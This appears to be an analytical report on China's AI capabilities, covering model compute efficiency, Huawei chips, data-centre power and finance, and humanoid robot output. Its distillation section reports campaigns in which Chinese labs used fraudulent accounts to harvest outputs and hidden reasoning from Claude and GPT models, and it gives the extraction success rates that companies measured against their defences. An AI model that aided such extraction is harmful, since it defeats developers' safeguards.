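Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, like some other large models, is divided into parts called experts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes much less computation than it would if every parameter were active, because the number of operations is roughly six times the active parameters times the number of tokens in the training text.

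Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount in a comparable Chinese model. The total then comes to a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model that used all 2.8 trillion parameters for every token would need 27 times as many. At 30% of their rated 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could finish the run in six or seven weeks. Those chips provide less than 0.4% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese users can access.

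So China has plenty of chips for a run like this. The shortage has more effect on laboratories' other work. Cunningham estimates that the final run may be a fifth or less of a project's compute, with the rest going to trial models, tests of new designs and later stages of training. Laboratories also need chips to serve their customers.

Low-precision arithmetic lets laboratories do more with the same chips. Halving the number of bits in each number halves the memory it takes up and roughly doubles the speed of calculation on chips designed for it. K3 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, so they fill about 1.4 terabytes. In the older 16-bit format they would fill 5.6 terabytes, and just holding them would take 70 H100s instead of 18.

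Chinese laboratories also publish their methods, so others can use them without repeating the experiments, which helps a lot when compute is scarce. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of sparse attention, in which a model processing a long document uses only the most relevant earlier passages instead of every earlier word. Z.ai then used it in GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

None of these savings requires a stronger model elsewhere, so they would still work if China were ahead. But American companies can read the same papers, so the savings explain why the gap is so small only if Chinese laboratories use them better. Chinese engineers do seem to get somewhat more out of their hardware, since they have had to. V4 Pro cost less to run than its nearest American match on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs, though a low price can also mean a thin profit margin.

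### Distillation and the American response

Distillation depends on another developer being ahead, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

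How much distillation helped is disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens. The American open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for a comparable stage of training, so the amount they took was large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to V4.

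Interconnects nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and working out which outputs help is itself a research problem. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to generate these attempts itself, which takes up most of the compute, so copied answers cannot replace a laboratory's own chips.

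American companies tightened their defences in late 2026, mainly to protect the hidden reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which makes especially good training material. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, student models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better at cybersecurity than those trained on summaries of it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and said that Z.ai, among other companies, had tried to copy Claude while developing GLM-5.3. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that attempts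 to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are the companies' own measurements, and the attackers will adapt. Anyone who can open an account can also still get ordinary answers. But the defences will help test whether distillation has kept the gap small. If it has, Chinese models released in 2027 should fall further behind. K3.1 Pro's lag of up to nine months would fit that, although the defences are too recent to have had much effect on it.

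Whether Moonshot made K3 by distillation is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign that sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. Moonshot denied making K3 by distillation. The heaviest traffic came on 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch, so that traffic can't explain how good K3 was.

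### Training on Chinese chips

In 2025 DeepSeek abandoned an attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, which suggested that the chips were good enough to run models but not to train them. Two later models suggest that Chinese chips can be used for training too. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5 on Ascends, and the model came within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index. Meituan, a food-delivery company, disclosed that it had used more than 50,000 Chinese-made processors for LongCat 2.0.

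Cunningham checked whether Meituan's account was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion per token, so training on 35 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan described its chips as having less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. The run would take about 33 days on 50,000 of those. The account is consistent, but nobody outside the company has verified its statement that the run finished without returning to an earlier saved version. LongCat performs about as well as American companies' small, cheap models, well below the frontier.

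The evidence for V4 is weaker. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours in July 2026, and a transcript spread online. In it he put DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei Ascend processors, equal to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek then paused its next fundraising round. This makes it likely that the meeting took place, but it doesn't confirm every sentence of the transcript. Cunningham could only test whether the numbers were plausible. Four Ascends do about the work of one Nvidia chip when running models, but frontier training takes eight to ten. A fleet of 16,000 could serve DeepSeek's paying customers and do much of the later training. Reuters reported that Ascends did some of V4's training, but nothing public shows that they did the first and most demanding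 stage.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips, available for much of a year, could support a project on the scale of K3. That is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The final run would take about 49 days on 50,000 chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. China can therefore probably build a model like K3 without Nvidia, but it could run only a few such projects at a time. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

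### Whether a close follower could lead

Chinese laboratories may take longer to reach today's frontier than their current lag suggests. By scaling01's estimate, K3 matched what American companies had released about five months earlier. But if Chinese models keep improving at their recent rate, they will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone, the two laboratories improving fastest, give a delay of about nine months.

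Following also takes less compute than leading. A follower knows which abilities are possible and often roughly how the leader achieved them, so it can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. But it is becoming harder for China to make do with less compute, because training is shifting away from the first stage, where sparse models save so much. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites SemiAnalysis estimates that this stage's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share for later stages, including reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

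Chinese researchers can do original work. DeepSeek's sparse attention is one example, and K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research. If American progress stopped, they would probably take the lead within a year or so. They would then have to advance without a stronger model to copy and with fewer chips for experiments.

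#### Researchers

China trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but a large share of them work in the United States. Qian reports that people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers there in 2025. Of 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there six years later. Some prominent people have gone back, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and researchers with too few chips have less freedom to test their ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

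Fewer researchers may now be leaving China. The Stanford index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, The Next Web reports. Qian's figure of 87 out of 100 doesn't contradict this, because it covers only people who had moved by 2019, not those who have since chosen to stay in China. Fewer departures would strengthen Chinese laboratories more over a decade than over the next two years.

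#### Aims

Some Chinese companies aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AI as capable as people would be only a starting point and that the goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said since the company's early days that its purpose is to build human-level general AI. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the mid-2026 frontier by early 2027, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

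The government has focused on spreading the use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and does not call for a race to superintelligence. Beijing has also kept Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200, the best chip on offer to them, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected superintelligence within a few years. But official plans are weak evidence of what Beijing would do if an American company came visibly close to superintelligence. It could redirect chips and money to one national project within months, and Chinese laboratories have already shown that they could put them to use.

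## Money and electricity for Chinese data centres

A national project would have to house its chips, pay for them and supply them with power. Outsiders can follow some of that work by satellite. The best-documented example is Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the campus has about 81,000 H100e, 170 MW of power for the computing hardware (IT power) and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e and 351 MW by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

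### How Epoch AI measured Horinger

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a data centre's power use from that equipment. Analysts count the cooling units in high-resolution satellite images, measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of products to estimate how much heat such units can remove. They then subtract a little for lights and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven towers, almost exactly the capacity in the permit.

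The images also help to show whether a building is running. A satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant, so a spinning fan leaves coloured fringes in the picture. Epoch AI concluded from these fringes that a third building at Horinger had started up by August 2026.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains the estimate in more detail. Four buildings at Horinger have dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, and three are in use. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding district reportedly hold equipment, and 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, close to the 216 MW Epoch AI expects when the fourth building opens around the end of December. The substation can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, both consistent with the estimate. Epoch AI inferred the types and numbers of chips from Huawei's sales, estimating about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000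 older 910Bs.

Horinger is probably Huawei's largest site but not China's. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a bigger one elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance. The table compares both with SpaceX's Colossus 2, which runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, as it stood in mid-2026:

| | Horinger | VNET Ulanqab | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 123,000 | 1,112,000 |
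| IT power | 170 MW | 221 MW | 946 MW |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 557 | 1,175 |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $8.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100e per $1 million | 13 | 15 | 31 |

Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute because it has about a quarter as many chips and each is about 28% as fast. Epoch AI's *Data centers* has since raised the figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. The two Chinese sites use mostly the same chip, so the 17% difference in their compute per megawatt suggests how rough these estimates are.

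Colossus 2, the American site, gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger, the Chinese one. A chip at Colossus 2, with its share of the server and network, needs about 2.2 kilowatts, compared with 1.5 at Horinger, but it does three and a half times as much arithmetic.

The cost figures are much weaker evidence. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power whatever chips a site uses, so the comparison per dollar only repeats the comparison per megawatt. Horinger may well have cost less than the estimated $6.4 billion. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will make 880,000 H100e this year, which works out to roughly $14,000 per H100e, or $1.1 billion for all the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI's method allots $4.4 billion to the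 site's servers and networks, which include much more than the AI chips but probably don't cost four times as much.

Horinger's next building will do less arithmetic per megawatt than the present ones because Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950DT, is less energy-efficient at arithmetic than its older one. Epoch AI expects the building to hold about 76,000 950DTs, which would add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or 274 per megawatt. That figure understates the building's usefulness because it leaves out the 950DT's faster memory.

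### Whether cheap electricity makes up for weak chips

China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total of about 4,300 TWh. It added over 400 GW of generating capacity that year, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added around 50 GW. Solar panels and wind turbines produce well below their rated capacity on average, so China's lead in usable electricity from new capacity is large but less than eightfold.

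China also has less data-centre capacity to power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count just over 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China and expect 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. If data centres draw 70% of their capacity on average, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range for large AI sites, those in China would use about 150 TWh a year, or 1.5% of the country's 2024 electricity generation. Those in the United States would use about 340 TWh, or 8% of US generation in 2024.

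Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, so the Chinese figure is uncertain. The rating agency Moody's expects 67 GW in China and 100 GW in the United States by 2030, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms’ AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). Working back at Moody's growth rates gives about 59 GW in the United States for 2026, close to the count by Everlyn and colleagues, but 33 GW in China, well above their count for that country. Even if China reaches 67 GW and fills those data centres with AI hardware at today's efficiency, they would do the work of 27 GW of American ones, because Chinese chips are weaker.

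Cheap power can offset a Chinese site's higher electricity use. If a Chinese site needs 2.5 times as much electricity as an American one for the same compute, their bills would be equal at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 8 cents in America. But electricity costs little compared with the hardware. At 8 cents, and with 30% extra for cooling and other overheads, electricity would cost about $800 a year for each H100e at Colossus 2 and about $1,900 at Horinger. Each H100e at Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 to install. So a low electricity price helps China only a little, and inefficient chips don't hurt it much, as long as the grid can supply the power.

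China's grid can probably supply enough electricity for its AI data centres. Running every AI chip Huawei makes in 2026 at full load for a year would take about 21 TWh, or 0.2% of China's generation. Getting the power to the right place is harder, so the government's Eastern Data, Western Compute programme steers energy-intensive computing towards western regions with cheap electricity. Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Wind and solar farms there sometimes produce more than the grid can use, and data centres can absorb part of the surplus. The government wants data centres to get 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of the decade, which will require storage or backup for calm nights.

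In January 2026, the Chinese investment bank CICC contrasted China's need for chips with the United States' more pressing shortage of power, according to The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also treats electricity supply and transmission as the main limits on new AI data centres outside China.

### Two gigawatt sites with too few chips

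DeepSeek is reportedly planning a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites a Bloomberg report that the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reporting relies on people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek wants would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger has today. At the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building, they would use about 280 MW, less than a third of the site's one-gigawatt capacity. Using all of that capacity would take about 560,000 chips. Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and it has many customers besides DeepSeek.

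Z.ai is further along. It has finished a 1 GW site for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to a single anonymous source in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. At Horinger's compute per megawatt, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100e, more than half of Huawei's output for the year. Z.ai's buildings will therefore probably be partly empty for some time, unless other Chinese chipmakers can supply many of the chips.

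### Spending on both sides

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) forecasts that Chinese firms will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. The 2026 figure is 15% to 20% of the American level. The gap is narrowing. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Rhodium put it at about ten to one in 2025.

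Other comparisons mostly differ in what they include. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs projected spending of $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones. China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argued that China spends a quarter as much as the United States, or $220 billion against $840 billion. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) shows that the Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. The remaining $160 billion is capital spending, which is 19% of the American figure and within Rhodium's range.

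The gap in private investment was much wider in 2025, at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. These figures are a poor guide to what China can spend because they exclude most of the state's money and what large companies such as Alibaba spend out of their own income. They are also already out of date. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The 2026 total includes money from stock market listings.

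Investors have paid high prices for these start-ups. Ifeng reports Rhodium's calculation that DeepSeek is worth 163 times its annual revenue, Moonshot 50 times and Z.ai 46 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Established Chinese cloud companies find it harder to raise money, because their shares trade at lower multiples than their American rivals' and the market for their bonds is shallower. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, down from 170 billion a year earlier. They spent 208 billion yuan on capital investment in those six months, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*, and are borrowing more and selling short-term investments to pay for it.

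#### Revenue

Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张 puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. ByteDance led the Chinese group with $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion and Z.ai with $1.8 billion. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax each had $1 billion or a little less. The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of access to their models, so they exclude any revenue AI adds to advertising and shopping.

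Part of the gap comes from low prices and users who don't pay. Another part comes from publishing the models' parameters, which spreads Chinese AI quickly but means that most of the income goes to whoever has the chips to run it. Z.ai published the parameters of GLM-5.3 Flash when it released the model on 26 August 2026, and within a day 12 other companies were selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. By mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai, and Z.ai's share of the model's traffic there had fallen from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

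Chinese AI revenue covers less than 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue of $105 billion is also only about 13% of American data-centre investment, so companies in both countries are spending far more on AI infrastructure than they earn from AI. The American companies can fund the gap for longer because their other businesses are larger and they can borrow more. Five of them raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026.

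DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (quoted in Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, thinks finance will probably be more decisive than chips in the long run (*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026).

### What the state adds

By Rhodium's count, state funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state-backed investors supply 47%, and banks, most of them state-owned, supply another 14%. Much of the money comes through government guidance funds, which central and local governments set up to invest in industries they want to promote. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that state investors lead some of the largest financing rounds and have a disproportionate influence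 on what companies build.

In June 2026 China announced a five-year plan to spend 2 trillion yuan, or about $295 billion, on a national network of AI data centres, according to Enki AI's *China AI Data Center Expansion*. That averages $59 billion a year, less than American companies now invest in data centres in a single month.

Beijing could put more money into data centres. This year's 932 billion yuan is about 0.7% of China's annual output, while American data-centre investment is more than 2% of American output. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that China is investing too little and should use state funds and bank credit to catch up, since it has no stock market boom to finance the investment.

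Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that the country's banks and public finances are becoming less effective at supporting growth. In *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024) found that the economic slowdown was reducing the money available for industrial policy. AI investment has still doubled this year, so the shortage has not yet reached the sector Beijing cares about most. An economy-wide shortage of funds may hurt other industries first.

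### Whether authoritarian rule helps

An authoritarian government can tell banks where to lend, assign land and move a project to the front of the queue for a grid connection. The sites in the table give no sign that these powers get data centres built faster in China than in the United States. Huawei took 20 months to get from clearing land at Horinger to running its first building. VNET, whose project began with a signing ceremony with the city government of Ulanqab, took 15 months to open a first 38 MW building. SpaceX took about eight months to bring 239 MW into operation at Colossus 2.

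SpaceX had the advantage of building next to an existing building, and it put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. It also builds unusually quickly, so three sites are not enough to settle the question. Chinese builders may also sometimes be waiting for chips. One building at Horinger was nearly complete in February 2025 but did not start running until around May 2026, though installing cooling towers accounted for some of that delay.

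The clearest drawback of state direction is that data centres get built in the wrong places. Local governments compete to attract favoured industries, and many AI data centres went up far from the companies that would use them. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a state research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing capacity. That figure covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips, but the same article describes a glut of AI data centres with mismatched chips and weak demand.

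The glut may have eased since. Everlyn and colleagues call the idea that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. But about a quarter of the racks around Horinger are still unoccupied, and in November 2026 an official Communist Party publication warned against building data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). Idle buildings and a chip shortage can easily exist together, because local officials can have data centres built even when they can't get H200 chips to put in them. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* adds that state capital can fund supply but can't make customers pay for the service.

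Founders also face political risk. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The listing was worth about $37 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech the month before. A long campaign against internet companies followed. This risk does not seem to be deterring investors in 2026, as start-ups are raising 20 times as much as last year. But those investors are betting that Beijing will keep favouring AI, even though it has kept Nvidia's H200 chips from companies that want them.

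So far, authoritarian rule has not let China raise more money for data centres than the United States has through ordinary capital markets. It could become an advantage if American investors lost faith in AI, because the large cloud companies would probably cut back within months, while the Chinese government could tell state banks to keep lending.

### The order of the shortages

One way to compare the three limits is to ask what it would take to match the seven million H100e that forecasts gave OpenAI for the end of 2026, using hardware like Horinger's:

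| Resource | Needed for 7 million H100e | Compared with what China has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 7 million H100e | 8 years of Huawei's 2026 output |
| Money | about $560 billion | 4 years of China's 2026 AI investment |
| Electricity | about 170 TWh a year | under 2% of 2024 generation |

The cost estimate uses Epoch AI's flat cost per gigawatt, which is probably too high for China. Chips are the tightest limit. At the same cost per gigawatt, this year's $139 billion would pay for about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, twice what Huawei can make. Some of the money goes to other Chinese chipmakers and to data centres abroad, but Chinese companies can clearly afford more chips than Huawei can supply.

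That order could change by 2030. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. Installing them at Horinger's cost and efficiency would require roughly $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, five to seven times what Rhodium expects China to invest in 2027. Better chips should reduce the cost, but even half that amount would be far more than Chinese technology companies can now finance from their own income. The electricity needed would still equal only 3% or 4% of what China generated in 2024. Wright's prediction about finance would then be right, and the pace of construction would depend on how much of the cost Beijing was willing to make its banks finance.

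## China's robot industry and how fast it could grow

China leads in robots much as the United States leads in AI chips. Chinese companies made about 95% of the roughly 20,000 humanoids (robots with two legs and two arms) shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a BofA Global Research estimate. The estimate appears in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, a Reuters investigation published by SigmaLive. No part of a robot's body is as hard to make as an advanced chip, so factories could raise output quickly. But most humanoids sold so far do little useful work, and robots that struggle to carry crates could hardly replace soldiers.

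### Output and prices

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots for 2025, according to TechNode (2026), while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts the total at 16,000. Estimates of China's share that year range from about 80% to BofA's 95%.

The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. TechNode (2026) reported in August that Smart Analytics Global had counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, more than 97% of them Chinese. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. A Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The counts may differ partly because the groups define "humanoid" differently. Counterpoint includes machines from the Chinese company Galbot, whose best-known model has a head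 and two arms but rolls on wheels.

Counterpoint's figures are the easiest to follow over time. It recorded shipments of more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 total. An official at China's industry ministry expects the country to build over 100,000 in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with any count except the committee's.

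Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, had 28.8%, 26.1% and 19.8% of world humanoid shipments in the third quarter. The American companies Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

China is also strong in four-legged robots, which are already sold for inspection, security and surveillance. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers worldwide made about 81,000 in 2025 and that Unitree had roughly 40% of the market. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and their cheapest models cost about $1,600.

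Humanoids are getting cheaper too. The average price of Kuavo, a full-size model from Leju Robotics, fell 26% in 2025 to about $46,000. Unitree's small G1 costs around €11,650, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

Industrial robots are a much larger business. China installed 295,000 in 2024, 54% of the world's total, and had just over two million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). The federation counted 38,000 installations in the United States in 2025 (*US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*, 2026) and estimates that China installed about ten times as many. Chinese output of industrial robots rose 32.3% in the first ten months of 2026, according to official statistics in 王's *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026).

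China's official output figures don't match the international ones. MERICS puts Chinese production at 556,000 industrial robots a year, almost as many as the 570,000 arms that Denain and Rivière estimate the whole world made in 2025. The Chinese statistics probably cover more kinds of machine.

### Growth after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière asked how fast robot output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started from current production and its trend since 2022:

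| Type | World output, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière consider the trend unreliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031.

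Growth may already have slowed a little. Counterpoint counted average shipments of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 and 16,000 in the third quarter. At that rate, shipments would double about every eight months, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

To see how manufacturers respond to a sudden surge in demand, Denain and Rivière compared the growth of output before and after several wartime shocks. A figure of 2× means that output doubled each year:

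| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |

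They take a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they find most comparable. That excludes synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, but it also excludes drones, arguably the product most like a robot, so the range may be too generous. But a machine that could replace a worker cheaply would attract far more money than shells or drones have.

In Denain and Rivière's example, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that growth by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth a year, which would raise output to nearly 9 million a year after three years. Multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold growth, which would raise output to about 33 million. They round these results to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

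The starting point looks reasonable so far. Counterpoint's third-quarter count is equivalent to 64,000 humanoids a year. For that rate to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027, it would have to double every ten months, which is slower than the recent trend.

### The gearbox limit

Growth rates from past wars don't account for the specialized parts that robots need. The scarcest are reducers, precision gearboxes that lower a motor's speed and increase its force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, depending on its design.

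Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple humanoid with six planetary reducers, used in joints that bear a lot of weight, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and 3 million ÷ 6 is 500,000 humanoids. It makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers, and 2 million ÷ 4 is also 500,000. Other parts would run out later:

| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
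|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors, which measure the force on a joint | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure its position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are so plentiful that they don't limit production. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

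The limit of 500,000 is about nine times what manufacturers will probably ship in 2026, but it assumes that every reducer goes into a humanoid. Other industries also use reducers, and each quadruped needs four planetary reducers, by the study's figures. Denain and Rivière's example for the end of 2027, with 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year, would take 3.2 million planetary reducers, slightly more than the world now makes. Reducer factories therefore have to expand for present trends to continue, even without a demand shock.

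Better hands would need many more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, the units that produce motion, in each hand. Denain and Rivière think that hands this complex could increase the number of reducers in each robot threefold or more. If all the extra reducers were strain-wave reducers, today's output would supply only about 210,000 humanoids a year. However, warehouse work doesn't require such hands, and better software has already let robots do precise work with simple grippers.

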